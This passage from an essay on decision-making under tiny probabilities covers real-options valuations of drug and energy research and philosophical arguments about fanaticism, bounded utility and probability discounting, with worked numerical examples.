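*Valuation of a Biotech Company* (León and Piñeiro, 2004) applies a more elaborate model to PharmaMar, a Spanish company that developed cancer drugs from marine organisms. In May 2003, PharmaMar had four drugs in clinical trials and five in earlier tests. In the model, each drug's remaining cost and future income vary at random, and each drug has a yearly chance of outright failure. León and Piñeiro ran 60,000 simulations per drug, in which the company abandoned the drug whenever the next payment exceeded the drug's estimated value.

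They valued PharmaMar at €1,217.9 million with the option to abandon drugs and €1,201.4 million without it, so the option added only €16.5 million, or 1.4%. This is much smaller than the Agouron figures, but it measures something narrower. Both PharmaMar valuations already account for drugs that fail outright by discounting all later revenues and costs. The €16.5 million is the extra value of being able to drop a drug that still works but has become too expensive.

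Even this narrow option can determine whether a drug at the earliest stage is worth developing. León and Piñeiro valued a hypothetical drug at the start of preclinical testing at −€2.1 million without the option and €9.1 million with it. In 44% of their simulations, the company dropped the drug before approval.

PharmaMar's parent company, Zeltia, was publicly traded, so León and Piñeiro could compare their result with its share price. They estimated that a share was worth €7.57, and it closed at €7.75 at the beginning of June. The median of 17 analysts' targets was €7.20, although individual targets ranged from €3.80 to €19.00.

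This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In their first version of the model, a drug's income kept growing at the same rate until the patent expired. That version valued PharmaMar at €1,883 million, which would have implied about €10.90 for a Zeltia share. They considered a second version, in which growth stopped once sales peaked, more realistic, and supported that choice partly by pointing to the share price. They also took their sales forecasts from a bank's valuation of Zeltia and their volatility estimate from Zeltia's own shares.

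The change in the sales forecast cut the company's value by €665 million, forty times what the option to abandon added. As with Agouron, the result depends mainly on how well the analyst guesses an approved drug's sales.

### How companies use the idea

Companies can follow option reasoning without calculating an option's value. In a 2004 study, Rita McGrath and Atul Nerkar looked for signs of this in pharmaceutical companies' patents. A first patent in a new field gives a company a foothold, and a second suggests that it has decided to continue. They found that the decision to continue depended on the breadth of the opportunity, the company's experience and its competitors' actions, roughly as option theory would predict. A manager with ordinary good judgement might respond to the same things, so the patents can't show that anyone was thinking about options.

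Formal use is much rarer. Marcus Hartmann and Ali Hassan surveyed the industry in 2006 and found that companies treated option analysis as an auxiliary tool at most, and that its complexity deterred many of them. NPV remained the standard. Lint had already observed that general managers barely considered the method, despite the attention Merck attracted in the business press.

A drug company that multiplies each phase's cost by the chance of reaching it has already counted the value of stopping after a failed trial, and can call the result a net present value (NPV). Regulators require the phases whichever valuation method the company uses. The full option method mostly adds the value of reacting to prices, costs and competitors along the way, which is also the hardest part to estimate.

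### Many bets at once

A company with one drug at a 9% chance will probably fail. A company with 30 such drugs will probably have a success, as long as the results are independent. The chance of at least one success among n projects, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 30 independent projects each have a 9% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. In the three-trial example, each project costs 47.5 on average, so 30 cost about 1,425, and a single success brings in 2,000.

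Pooling projects helps very little when the odds are very long. Thirty projects with a one-in-a-million chance each have, together, a 0.003% chance of producing at least one success. A funder would need about 2.8 million of them to reach 94%. A drug funder, by contrast, can expect to see a portfolio pay off within a career.

In 2012, Jose-Maria Fernandez, Roger Stein and Andrew Lo proposed financing many drug projects through one very large fund. Their simplest example is a cancer drug that costs $200 million to develop, has a 5% chance of success and would be worth $12.3 billion after ten years if it succeeded. The expected return is 11.9% a year, but the usual outcome is a total loss, so few investors would put all their money into it. A fund that backs 150 independent drugs of this kind has the same expected return and a 99.95% chance of at least one success.

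Such a fund could also borrow. Pension funds and insurers that would never buy shares in a single drug project might buy the fund's bonds, because its drugs are very unlikely to all fail. Fernandez and colleagues simulated funds of $5–15 billion using the records of cancer drugs from 1990 to 2011. In the simulations, shareholders earned 8.9–11.4% a year on average, and bondholders 5–8%. The 5% chance of success in their simple example is close to the 4.7% that Chancellor reports for cancer drugs today, so the example is still realistic even though the success rate has fallen.

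The weak point is the assumption that the bets are independent. Suppose all 30 drugs rely on one theory of a disease, and the theory has an even chance of being true. If it is false, every drug fails. If it is true, each drug has an 18% chance of success. Each drug still has a 9% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops from 94% to 50%, and adding more drugs based on the same theory can't raise it above 50%. Bets on AI may share causes of failure more than drugs for unrelated diseases do.

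### Energy research as insurance

Much energy research aims at technologies that nobody would use at today's prices. Whether they become useful depends on events outside the laboratory, such as a fuel shortage or a new climate policy.

Suppose a government can spend $2 billion to develop a power source that would produce electricity at $90 per megawatt-hour. Electricity from gas costs $60, with an 80% chance of staying at that price and a 20% chance of rising to $120. Its expected price is therefore $72, so an analyst who looked only at that figure would conclude that the new source is too expensive and the research worthless.

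But the government doesn't have to use the technology if gas stays cheap. If gas becomes expensive, the technology saves $30 per megawatt-hour, or $15 billion on 100 million megawatt-hours a year for five years. A 20% chance of saving that much is worth $3 billion, which is more than the research costs. This ignores discounting and assumes that the research succeeds. If the research had only a 50% chance of success, the expected saving would be $1.5 billion and the government should refuse to fund it, unless it could pay in stages.

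This kind of energy research works much like insurance. It returns nothing in four cases out of five, and it pays out when energy is expensive and the economy is probably suffering. A country that dislikes risk should therefore be willing to pay somewhat more for it than the expected saving.

An unused technology can look like a failed one. In 2001, the US National Research Council reviewed more than 20 years of government research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels, and addressed this problem by separating "options benefits" from the savings that research had already produced and from general additions to knowledge. Options benefits come from technologies that are ready, or nearly so, but would be worth using only if prices or policies changed.

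The council estimated that efficiency research had cost about $7 billion and brought about $30 billion in net economic benefits, in 1999 dollars. Most of the benefits came from a few modest projects, including better refrigerator compressors and window coatings, much as a few successful drugs pay for the rest. The separate category for options is useful, but it also tempts officials to list every disappointing project there, so it needs some estimate of how likely the favourable conditions are.

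In 2003, Graham Davis and Brandon Owens estimated that the future supply of renewable electricity in the United States was worth $30.6 billion, net of federal research spending. They treated renewables as an option that gains value when fossil fuel becomes expensive, and modelled fuel prices as uncertain. They credited 86% of the value to past research and 14% to continued funding at $300 million a year for 20 years. They estimated that the best level of funding would be about $1.2 billion a year, four times as much.

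Because 86% of the option's value already existed and would remain if research stopped, only the other 14%, about $4.3 billion, counts in favour of more spending. Afzal Siddiqui, Chris Marnay and Ryan Wiser returned to the problem in 2007 with a binomial lattice, which makes it easier to follow the decisions a government could take, such as abandoning the research. Estimates like these depend on how fuel prices are expected to change, and a new technology's own costs can change as well.

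### An option on energy prices, ten years later

Lint later checked how one of his own valuations had turned out. In the early 1990s, the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens was considering a pilot plant for a new ironmaking process that would use coal directly, without coking plants. The project had a negative NPV, and so did the pilot plant on its own. Lint treated the pilot plant as an option to convert the whole works later. He estimated the volatility from past coal and oil prices, applied Black–Scholes, and found that unstable energy prices made the option worth buying.

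Several of the assumptions failed. Hoogovens had no fixed date for deciding because it kept its old coking plants in good condition and made them more efficient, which also reduced the advantage of the new process. The technology changed when the engineers moved to a different furnace design. An alliance with an American steel company then let Hoogovens share the risk of development.

The managers also cared much more about whether a process that worked in the laboratory would work at full size than about energy prices. The valuation measured the uncertainty in energy prices, which was easy to do with decades of coal and oil prices available, but left out the uncertainty about scaling up, which mattered most to the managers. Lint suggests that managers combine option models with simpler scoring methods.

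Hoogovens did benefit from flexibility, but in ways the formula had not included. It could improve the old process, redirect the research and find a partner.

### Tests and prices

A drug trial resolves what Pindyck called technical uncertainty. Whether to use an energy option depends on future prices and policy, and energy research lets a government respond to them. Energy is the largest subject among the option studies that Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed, most of which value only the option to defer an investment.

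Nuclear fusion involves both kinds of uncertainty. Engineers don't yet know whether a fusion plant can produce electricity reliably, and nobody knows what electricity will cost when one is ready. A drug company can often abandon a bad idea after spending $5 million, but fusion's backers have to pay for much of the expensive stage before they learn whether the idea works. ITER, the international experimental reactor in France, has to be built before researchers can use it to answer their main questions. In 2024 its managers postponed full operation to 2039, about four years later than planned, and expected the project to cost about €5 billion more.

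Drug and energy researchers can make large bets on unlikely successes without relying on tiny probabilities, partly because they can check the odds. The 6.7% rate for drugs is based on almost 11,000 programmes, so its sampling error is only about half a percentage point. Whether one counts programmes or ingredients matters far more, but it changes the rate only by a factor of two. Fuel prices also have a long record, but it is a poor guide to new climate laws, so analysts have to rely on judgement for those.

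The prizes also have limits. Even if a drug sold as well as Humira, every dollar of its $200 billion in sales was profit, and the later trials were free, a $5 million Phase I trial would be a bad investment with a chance of success below 1 in 40,000. In energy, the limit is what a country would otherwise have spent. The new power source in the gas example can save at most $15 billion, so a $2 billion programme needs at least a 13% chance that gas becomes expensive to break even.

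## Why some accept any odds when the prize is large enough

A drug's sales and a country's fuel bill limit how small a chance is worth paying for. Without such a limit, paying in stages no longer guards against fanatical reasoning, as a small change to the three-trial example shows.

### The three trials at 1 in 11 million

Suppose the first trial's chance of success falls by a factor of a million, from 0.5 to 0.0000005, while the costs and the other two chances stay the same. The prize rises by the same factor, from $2 billion to $2 quadrillion, more than fifteen times what the world produces in a year. The company's chance of collecting it is now about 1 in 11 million. Here is the backward calculation again, in millions of dollars.

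| Decision | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Cost | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third trial | 0.6 | 2,000,000,000 | 150 | 1,199,999,850 |
| Second trial | 0.3 | 1,199,999,850 | 30 | 359,999,925 |
| First trial | 0.0000005 | 359,999,925 | 10 | 170 |

The project's value has risen from 132.5 to about 170. Its expected payoff is still 180, because the longer odds and the larger prize cancel out, but the company now almost never gets past the first trial, so its expected cost drops from 47.5 to 10. Multiplying the prize by another million and dividing the probability of success by another million would leave the value at about 170.

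All five conditions for option value can hold here. Investing in stages limits the loss but doesn't check whether the estimated odds are right. If the first trial's true chance of success were 1 in 200 million instead of 1 in 2 million, the project would be worth −8.2 and the company should decline. The company would not discover the mistake by running the trial, since it would almost certainly fail either way.

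With the prize fixed at $2 quadrillion, the company should still refuse if the first trial has less than about a 1 in 36 million chance of success. A fanatical backer would respond to such low odds with a larger prize, and some philosophers think the backer is right if the larger prize is real.

### A thousand small trades

Beckstead and Thomas reach this question through a series of trades that each look harmless. Suppose a donor is certain to save one life. Someone offers her a 99% chance of saving ten lives instead, then a 98% chance of saving 100, and so on. Each trade multiplies her chance of success by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten.

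| Trades made | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 billion |
| 100 | 37% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10⁵⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Each trade seems worth making, but after 1,000 of them the donor has given up a life she was sure to save for about a 4 in 100,000 chance of saving anyone. In the original story, the devil makes 50,000 such offers to a dying man, who ends up with less than one chance in 10²¹ of an extremely long life and dies that night.

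There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects must adopt at least one of them.

- **Recklessness** means accepting the whole chain, which amounts to fanaticism.
- **Timidity** means rejecting a trade somewhere. However strictly one defines a slight drop in probability, there is some prize and some slight drop that no larger prize can make up for.
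- **Non-transitivity** means accepting each trade but denying that the last gamble is better than the first. A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If timidity is false, a large enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability, so a chain of improvements leads from certainty down to any probability above zero. If betterness is transitive, the end of the chain is better than the beginning, which is recklessness. The chain can pass any threshold above zero, even if the drops get smaller, because once the probability is close to the threshold, one slight drop reaches it and another goes below.

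Timidity can rule out accepting a series of changes that each seem to be improvements. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid donor would not swap it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The raffle is then changed so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time a fault occurs and it saves 999. That is surely an improvement. The change is repeated, each time saving ten times as many lives if there is no fault and one fewer if there is. After 1,000 changes, a fault saves nobody, and the donor has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. If she accepts every change, she ends up with a gamble she would have refused to swap her original ticket for.

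Recklessness has consequences that are just as uncomfortable. A reckless person can always find a prize so large that he would prefer a 1/2 chance of it to what he has, then a larger one so good that he would prefer a 1/4 chance of it to the first prize, and so on. If a lottery offers a 1/2 chance of the first prize, 1/4 of the second, 1/8 of the third, and so on, he will value a ticket above every prize it could pay, so whatever he won, he would rather have a new ticket. This generalises the St Petersburg gamble, an old puzzle in which the prize doubles each time a coin fails to land heads. Beckstead and Thomas also prove that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any nonzero chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

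They leave non-transitivity mostly to others and do not choose between the remaining two.

### Wilkinson's argument

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020), an earlier version of the paper that defines fanaticism, argues for the view step by step. Wilkinson starts with the most common objection, that the view is simply incredible, and replies that people have poor instincts about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of error as on one with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

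These findings are good evidence that people wrongly round 1% down to zero. They are much weaker evidence that people are wrong to dismiss a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, since someone could stop ignoring 1% chances and still find a gamble at those odds absurd. Wilkinson therefore needs arguments in favor of accepting such gambles, and he offers several that do not assume expected value theory.

The first, the chain of trades, requires only transitivity and a principle he calls Minimal Tradeoffs, which holds that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for cutting its probability by some small, fixed proportion. He admits that an opponent could reject this principle without giving up much.

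The second argument makes refusing such gambles even harder to defend. Suppose a donor will not give up saving 1,000 lives for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. Would she give up saving one life for certain in exchange for such a chance?

Suppose someone would never give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more, however large the prize, but would give up one certain life if the prize were large enough, say 10¹⁵ lives. Multiplying both options in the second choice by 1,000 gives 1,000 certain lives against a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁸, and she must refuse that gamble. This violates Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same number should not change which is better.

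If she would not give up one life, or any smaller benefit, she avoids that inconsistency but faces another problem. Somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, where she would not prefer an astronomical benefit at the lower probability to a trivial benefit at the higher one. Since nobody knows real probabilities that precisely, she often could not tell which option was better.

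The weak point is Scale Independence. The entrepreneur with square-root utility reasonably violates it when she takes her existing wealth into account, because an extra million means less to her once she is rich. Wilkinson answers that this is true of money but not of moral value. Under totalism, the world's value is the total value of all the lives in it, so one more happy life adds the same amount however many there already are. This reply has some force for a donor who accepts totalism, but it gives a company no reason to value its thousandth billion as much as its first.

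### What happened in ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's best-known argument is based on an old objection to the view that a world is better the higher its average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because they count towards the average. Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face much the same problem.

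Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* has the clearest version of the argument, adapted from one by Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies. Suppose project X has a 10% chance of saving a billion people, and project Y has a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000. X is plainly better. Suppose also that historians do not know whether 1,000 Egyptians survived a flood, and that the Egyptians survived in exactly those cases where X would succeed. The table gives the number of people saved in each case.

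| | 10% chance | 0.1% chance | 89.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Project Y | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Egypt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Egypt together | 1,000,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y and Egypt together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

With Egypt included, Y offers a 10.1% chance of 1,000 lives and X offers a 10% chance of slightly more than a billion. For some such pair of probabilities, a timid donor must deny that the less likely prize is better, however large it is. If this applies to these figures, she must say that X is not better than Y once she takes Egypt into account, although neither project affects Egypt.

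It may seem suspicious that the flood and the project depend on the same piece of luck, so the 2020 paper makes them independent. It relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that almost every decision theorist accepts. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number, and she is very unsure how much value the ancient past contained. For any total value the world might reach, saving the one life makes the difference only if the past falls short of that total by one life or less, while the gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of making up any shortfall no larger than the prize. If her uncertainty about the past is spread over a wide enough range, a shortfall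 of one life or less is so unlikely that the gamble has the better chance of reaching the total. This can be true of every total at once, in which case stochastic dominance favours the gamble.

A Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, meets the condition if its middle half spans at least two million lives and the prize is large enough. So a donor who would refuse the gamble on its own must accept it when she includes her uncertainty about the past. In what Wilkinson calls the Indology objection, the donor could spend years on research and learn exactly how much value the little-known Indus Valley civilisation contained. If knowing a fixed amount of past value never changes her ranking, she can predict that she will refuse the gamble whatever she finds. Yet until she does the research, she must judge the gamble better.

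All of this assumes that we should judge an act by adding up value across the whole universe, past and future. Someone who looks only at the difference her own act makes has no reason to consider the flood or the Indus Valley. Tarsney replies that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not how much of the outcome we caused. A donor can reasonably hold that view, but a company answers to its shareholders for its own results, not for the total value in the universe.

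Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible given the costs of rejecting it. He also notes that the donor may know enough about the past to rule out the troublesome distributions, in which case the Egyptian problem would not arise in her choices.

### Russell's contradictions

The flood example relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected background to two options never changes which is better. Russell (2021) proves in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that Separability cannot be true in general if stochastic dominance is true and only the number of happy lives matters.

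His proof uses the St Petersburg gamble, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads. Lottery W creates two happy lives if heads comes on the first flip, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. By Separability, running W both here and in a distant galaxy should be better than running X here and Y there.

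Suppose one extra coin flip determines the results of X and Y. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice the number W creates. On tails, they swap. This gives X and Y the right probabilities, and together they always create as many lives as two copies of W. For example, if W creates four lives, X and Y create 1 + 7 = 8. Two copies of W therefore cannot be better than X and Y together.

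A defender of fanaticism can retreat to a weaker principle that covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell finds that this principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and the assumption that gains in one place can make up for losses in another, and that the three together imply fanaticism. But he asks why anyone should believe the weaker principle, since the natural reason for it, that distant events are irrelevant, also supports the general principle, which is false.

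The Indology objection runs into similar trouble. It depends on a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection: if option A would not be better than option B whatever you learned, then A is not better than B now. Take two independent lotteries of the St Petersburg kind, one of which is better because its prizes are slightly larger. Whatever the better lottery pays will be finite, and a fanatic values the other lottery above any finite amount. So he knows he will prefer the other lottery once he learns what the better one paid, yet he must prefer the better one now. Given stochastic dominance, Negative Reflection therefore rules out fanaticism, the conclusion it was meant to support.

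Here too, a weaker version of the principle supports the opposite conclusion. Russell replaces Negative Reflection with the sure-thing principle, which applies the same idea to a finite number of possible answers. Combined with several other assumptions, it implies that at least one of two kinds of fanaticism is true. One is the kind discussed so far. The other requires accepting a certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a vastly greater one. Protecting against disaster involves only this second kind, so a person might accept it while rejecting fanaticism about large prizes.

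Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. He writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange". He could keep the general principles by supposing, for example, that a galaxy eventually has no room for more value, so extra lives there cannot make up for losses here.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson concedes that his flood argument, as first stated, contradicts itself, and argues that more careful premises can still support fanaticism. That may be right, but the original argument started from a principle that seemed too obvious to deny, and the revised principle needs some other support.

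### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that it would be a mistake to respond to fanaticism's awkward consequences by adopting the opposite view. He treats both views as claims about what rationality requires. A fanatic thinks that people must accept any odds for some large enough prize, and an anti-fanatic thinks that people must sometimes refuse, however large the prize, so someone can reject both views.

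He also points out that real choices are rarely between a certainty and a tiny chance. A voter's candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and the vote raises it very slightly. Likewise, humanity might survive without money spent on preventing extinction, and the money makes survival slightly more likely. An anti-fanatic who wants to resist such cases therefore needs a more general principle. There must be some sure improvement and some small probability for which he always prefers the sure improvement to shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are.

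Tarsney proves that this leads in a circle. Suppose an anti-fanatic will always accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a much worse outcome to save one extra life for certain. He has a wheel with 1,000 equal sections, each of which saves 1,001 lives. He will accept a trade that adds one life to every section and then takes 1,001 lives from the first. He will then accept the same trade for the second section, the third, and so on. After all 1,000 trades, every section saves 1,000 lives, one fewer than at the start.

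| Trades made | Sections already cut | Sections not yet cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1,000 sections save 1,001 lives |
| 1 | 1 section saves 1 life | 999 sections save 1,002 lives |
| 2 | 2 sections save 2 lives | 998 sections save 1,003 lives |
| 999 | 999 sections save 999 lives | 1 section saves 2,000 lives |
| 1,000 | 1,000 sections save 1,000 lives | None |

He preferred every trade, but the trades took him from 1,001 lives for certain to 1,000 for certain. Since he must also prefer 1,001 to 1,000, his preferences are circular. A smaller threshold makes the circle longer but doesn't remove it.

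The proof needs three premises: any outcome could be at least slightly better, a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and preferences should not be circular. Tarsney thinks the last is the easiest to deny. Someone who ignores only shifts in probability below one in 10¹⁵ would need at least 10¹⁵ trades to complete a circle, and nobody will offer him that many. Tarsney still considers circular preferences a very serious problem. Standard versions of capped utility and of ignoring tiny chances avoid them, but only by permitting some trades that look fanatical in this wider sense.

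To turn the proof into an argument for fanaticism, Tarsney has to assume that a person can rank every pair of gambles, which he doubts. Even then, the argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism that is compatible with an upper limit on utility.

He therefore recommends a permissive view on which some gambles have no ranking until a person chooses between them. Someone offered the trades on the wheel may start with no opinion, except that 1,001 certain lives are better than 1,000. Each trade she accepts commits her to ranking the new wheel at least as high as the old one. She can accept 999 trades but must refuse the last, since accepting it would leave her with an outcome she already ranks below the start. In practice, she can behave almost like an anti-fanatic without ending up worse off for certain.

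Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, weighs both sides at greater length and defends a similar middle position. He holds that reasonable attitudes range from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical, and that only the most thorough forms of each are irrational. If he is right, one donor can fund a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast benefit while another refuses, and neither is necessarily making a mistake.

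### Finding a prize of the right size

Fanaticism is the view that for any probability of winning, however small, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble. An actual investment has one prize, and its size is a matter of fact, so even a convinced fanatic has to show that the prize is large enough for the odds.

The amount of money an investor can win is limited. A $10 million stake at odds of one in a trillion needs a prize of $10 quintillion to break even, and the world would take tens of thousands of years to produce that much at its present rate. No forecast of AI profits comes close. A company that invests in AI to make money must therefore argue that its chance is much better than one in a trillion, and it needs evidence about that chance whether or not fanaticism is true.

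A donor who counts future lives can justify accepting smaller odds. Russell cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that the cluster of galaxies around ours could hold 10²³ people. On Bostrom's most conservative figures, lowering the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by one part in a million million million million would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. This conclusion assumes that people will settle other galaxies and that future lives count as much as present ones. It also requires some reason to think that a particular donation would lower the risk by that much. No experiment could detect such a small effect or distinguish it from an equally small increase in risk.

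Beckstead and Thomas suggest that part of the intuition against recklessness may come from people's natural doubts, when the stakes are vast and the probabilities minute, about whether their evidence is reliable or someone is tricking them. The philosophers' examples exclude these doubts by stipulating the odds, but an investor in AI has to estimate them. If her estimate of the chance of success is a thousand times too high, she cannot make the prize a thousand times larger to compensate.

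## Why others cap value or ignore tiny probabilities

An investor who distrusts her estimate of a tiny chance has a practical reason to turn down the bet. Some decision theorists want a rule that would let her turn it down even if the estimate were right. Of the two best-known rules, one caps utility and the other treats chances below some threshold as zero. Both grew out of the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle.

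### The St Petersburg paradox

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the game in 1713, and his friend Gabriel Cramer later simplified it. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, she wins 2ⁿ dollars. She has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and this sum grows without limit. A player guided by expected value should therefore pay any price for a ticket, even though she will win $4 or less three times out of four. Nicolaus wrote that "no person of good sense" would pay even 20 coins, as Kosonen (2022) recounts in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*.

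Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If utility is the square root of winnings, a ticket is worth only $5.83 to a player with no other money. But if the prize is 4ⁿ dollars instead of 2ⁿ, the expected utility is infinite again, because the square root of 4ⁿ is 2ⁿ. The mathematician Karl Menger showed that larger prizes can always bring back the paradox if utility has no ceiling. Changing the prize from money to days of life has a similar effect, since an extra day may not lose value as days accumulate.

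Nicolaus preferred a different answer, that "cases which have a very small probability must be neglected".

In a real casino the puzzle disappears, because nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars (about $1.1 trillion), the ticket has an expected value of $41. The paradox still matters to anyone who thinks that value has no upper limit, and it can cost them money.

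Suppose the prizes are days of happy life, and a fanatic holds a ticket that always pays one day more than the standard game. However many days she wins, she will prefer a new standard ticket to those winnings and will pay $100 to swap. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 now to have the offer withdrawn. She could have kept her ticket without paying anything by refusing to swap. Decision theorists call a series of offers like this a money pump.

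### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility prevents this, because no ticket can be worth more than the ceiling, and some finite prizes come close to it. A simple scale of this kind is

u(x) = x / (x + K)

where x is the amount gained. Utility rises with x but never reaches 1, and K is the gain that gets halfway there. When x is much smaller than K, the scale is almost a straight line, so the holder behaves much like someone who maximises expected value.

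Suppose a company sets K at $1 trillion and considers the two versions of the three-trial project, each with an expected payoff of $180 million.

| | $2 billion prize | $2 quadrillion prize |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 9% | 0.000009% |
| Utility of the prize | 0.002 | 0.9995 |
| Expected utility | 0.00018 | 0.00000009 |
| Certain gain with the same utility | $180 million | $90,000 |
| Expected cost with staging | $47.5 million | $10 million |

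The company should fund the project with the $2 billion prize and refuse the other. A larger prize wouldn't make the other project worth funding, because even an unlimited prize has a utility of at most 1, which would raise the $90,000 by less than $50.

The company should accept the 9% chance if K is above about $650 million and refuse the tiny chance if K is below about $118 trillion. Nobody can observe K, but any value between those two figures leads to the same decisions.

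With a ceiling on value, the chance of success needed to justify a gamble rises with the amount a company gives up to take it, so K matters more when the stake is large. If K is $1 trillion, a company that could have $10 million for certain should refuse any gamble with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, however large the prize. If it could have $100 billion for certain, it should refuse any gamble with less than a 1 in 11 chance.

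The usual axioms for expected utility also imply that utility is bounded, as Kosonen notes, so anyone who accepts them for every possible gamble is committed to a ceiling on utility.

### What happens near the ceiling

The problem arises when outcomes are good enough to approach the limit, where even enormous further gains add almost no utility. Suppose a donor values saved lives on the same scale, with K at one million lives. Saving a billion people for certain has a utility of 0.999001. A 99.9% chance of saving any number of people, including everyone who will ever live, has an expected utility below 0.999. The donor should therefore refuse a 1 in 1,000 risk of saving no one, even for the chance to save vastly more people.

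The past can also distort the donor's choices. Suppose there is a 90% chance that history contained as much value as saving a billion lives, and a 10% chance that it contained almost none. One project will save a billion people if history was good, and another will save 10,000 people if it was not. The first project has an expected utility of only 0.00045, because it adds to a world already near the ceiling, while the second has an expected utility of 0.00099. The donor therefore prefers a 10% chance of saving 10,000 people to a 90% chance of saving a billion. Kosonen reports this objection from Beckstead and Thomas, who count a ceiling as a form of timidity.

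A utility scale can also have a lower limit, so that once an outcome is bad enough, adding many more miserable lives barely lowers its utility. In one of Kosonen's examples, a coin flip leads to a great many unhappy lives on heads and one person getting a lollipop on tails. A donor who uses such a scale may accept far more unhappy lives on heads in exchange for a second lollipop on tails.

Kosonen also proves that a ceiling conflicts with the idea that the value of a population is its total well-being, because anyone who combines the two will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some people. A variant of a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* shows how this can happen. A million people each want an extra year of life. A government can give a year to one of them, chosen at random, or take a one-in-a-million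 gamble that gives all of them a year and a day if it succeeds. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance either way, but the gamble offers an extra day, so everyone should prefer it. With K at one million years, the government's expected utility is about 0.000001 for the random gift and half that for the gamble, so it chooses the gift, which is worse for everyone.

A defender can reply that the random gift is sure to help somebody, while the gamble will almost certainly help nobody, and that a government may reasonably care about this. This reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up the idea that only individual people's interests matter.

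### Why a ceiling suits money better

These cases all involve many people, and they look much less troubling when the prize is one person's money. It is sensible to take a certain $1 million over a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a blank cheque. After the first few billion dollars, there is little left that one person would want to buy, so a cap on value describes their preferences fairly well.

A firm's cap on value should usually be much higher than an individual owner's. A founder who gained $1 trillion would spend almost all of it on things he hardly needs. The same gain split among 100 million shareholders and pension savers comes to $10,000 each, and the last dollar matters to them nearly as much as the first. But even a widely held firm cannot earn more than there is to buy, so a cap somewhere around the world's output is hard to dispute.

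Unlike the founder, a philanthropist who counts every life equally can't defend a cap on value by pointing to diminishing returns. She could still adopt one on the grounds that every alternative has worse consequences, but then she has to accept the odd choices it leads to near the limit.

### Ignoring small chances

The other remedy, probability discounting, ignores tiny probabilities and leaves the value of outcomes unchanged. In its simplest form, the decision-maker picks a threshold, ignores every outcome whose probability falls below it, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one, and maximises expected utility as usual. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits this, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should do it.

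The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion. The last column shows how much a St Petersburg ticket would be worth under each one.

| Proposer | Threshold | Basis | Value of a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 18th century | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day | $13 |
| Condorcet, 18th century | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily death risks of men aged 47 and 37 | $17 |
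| Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Personal judgement, within reason | $50 |

Buffon and Condorcet both looked for a risk small enough that sensible people don't worry about it. Both would decline the project with the $2 quadrillion prize. Monton's threshold is so low that the project's 1 in 11 million chance would count in full, so on his view the company should pay for the first trial.

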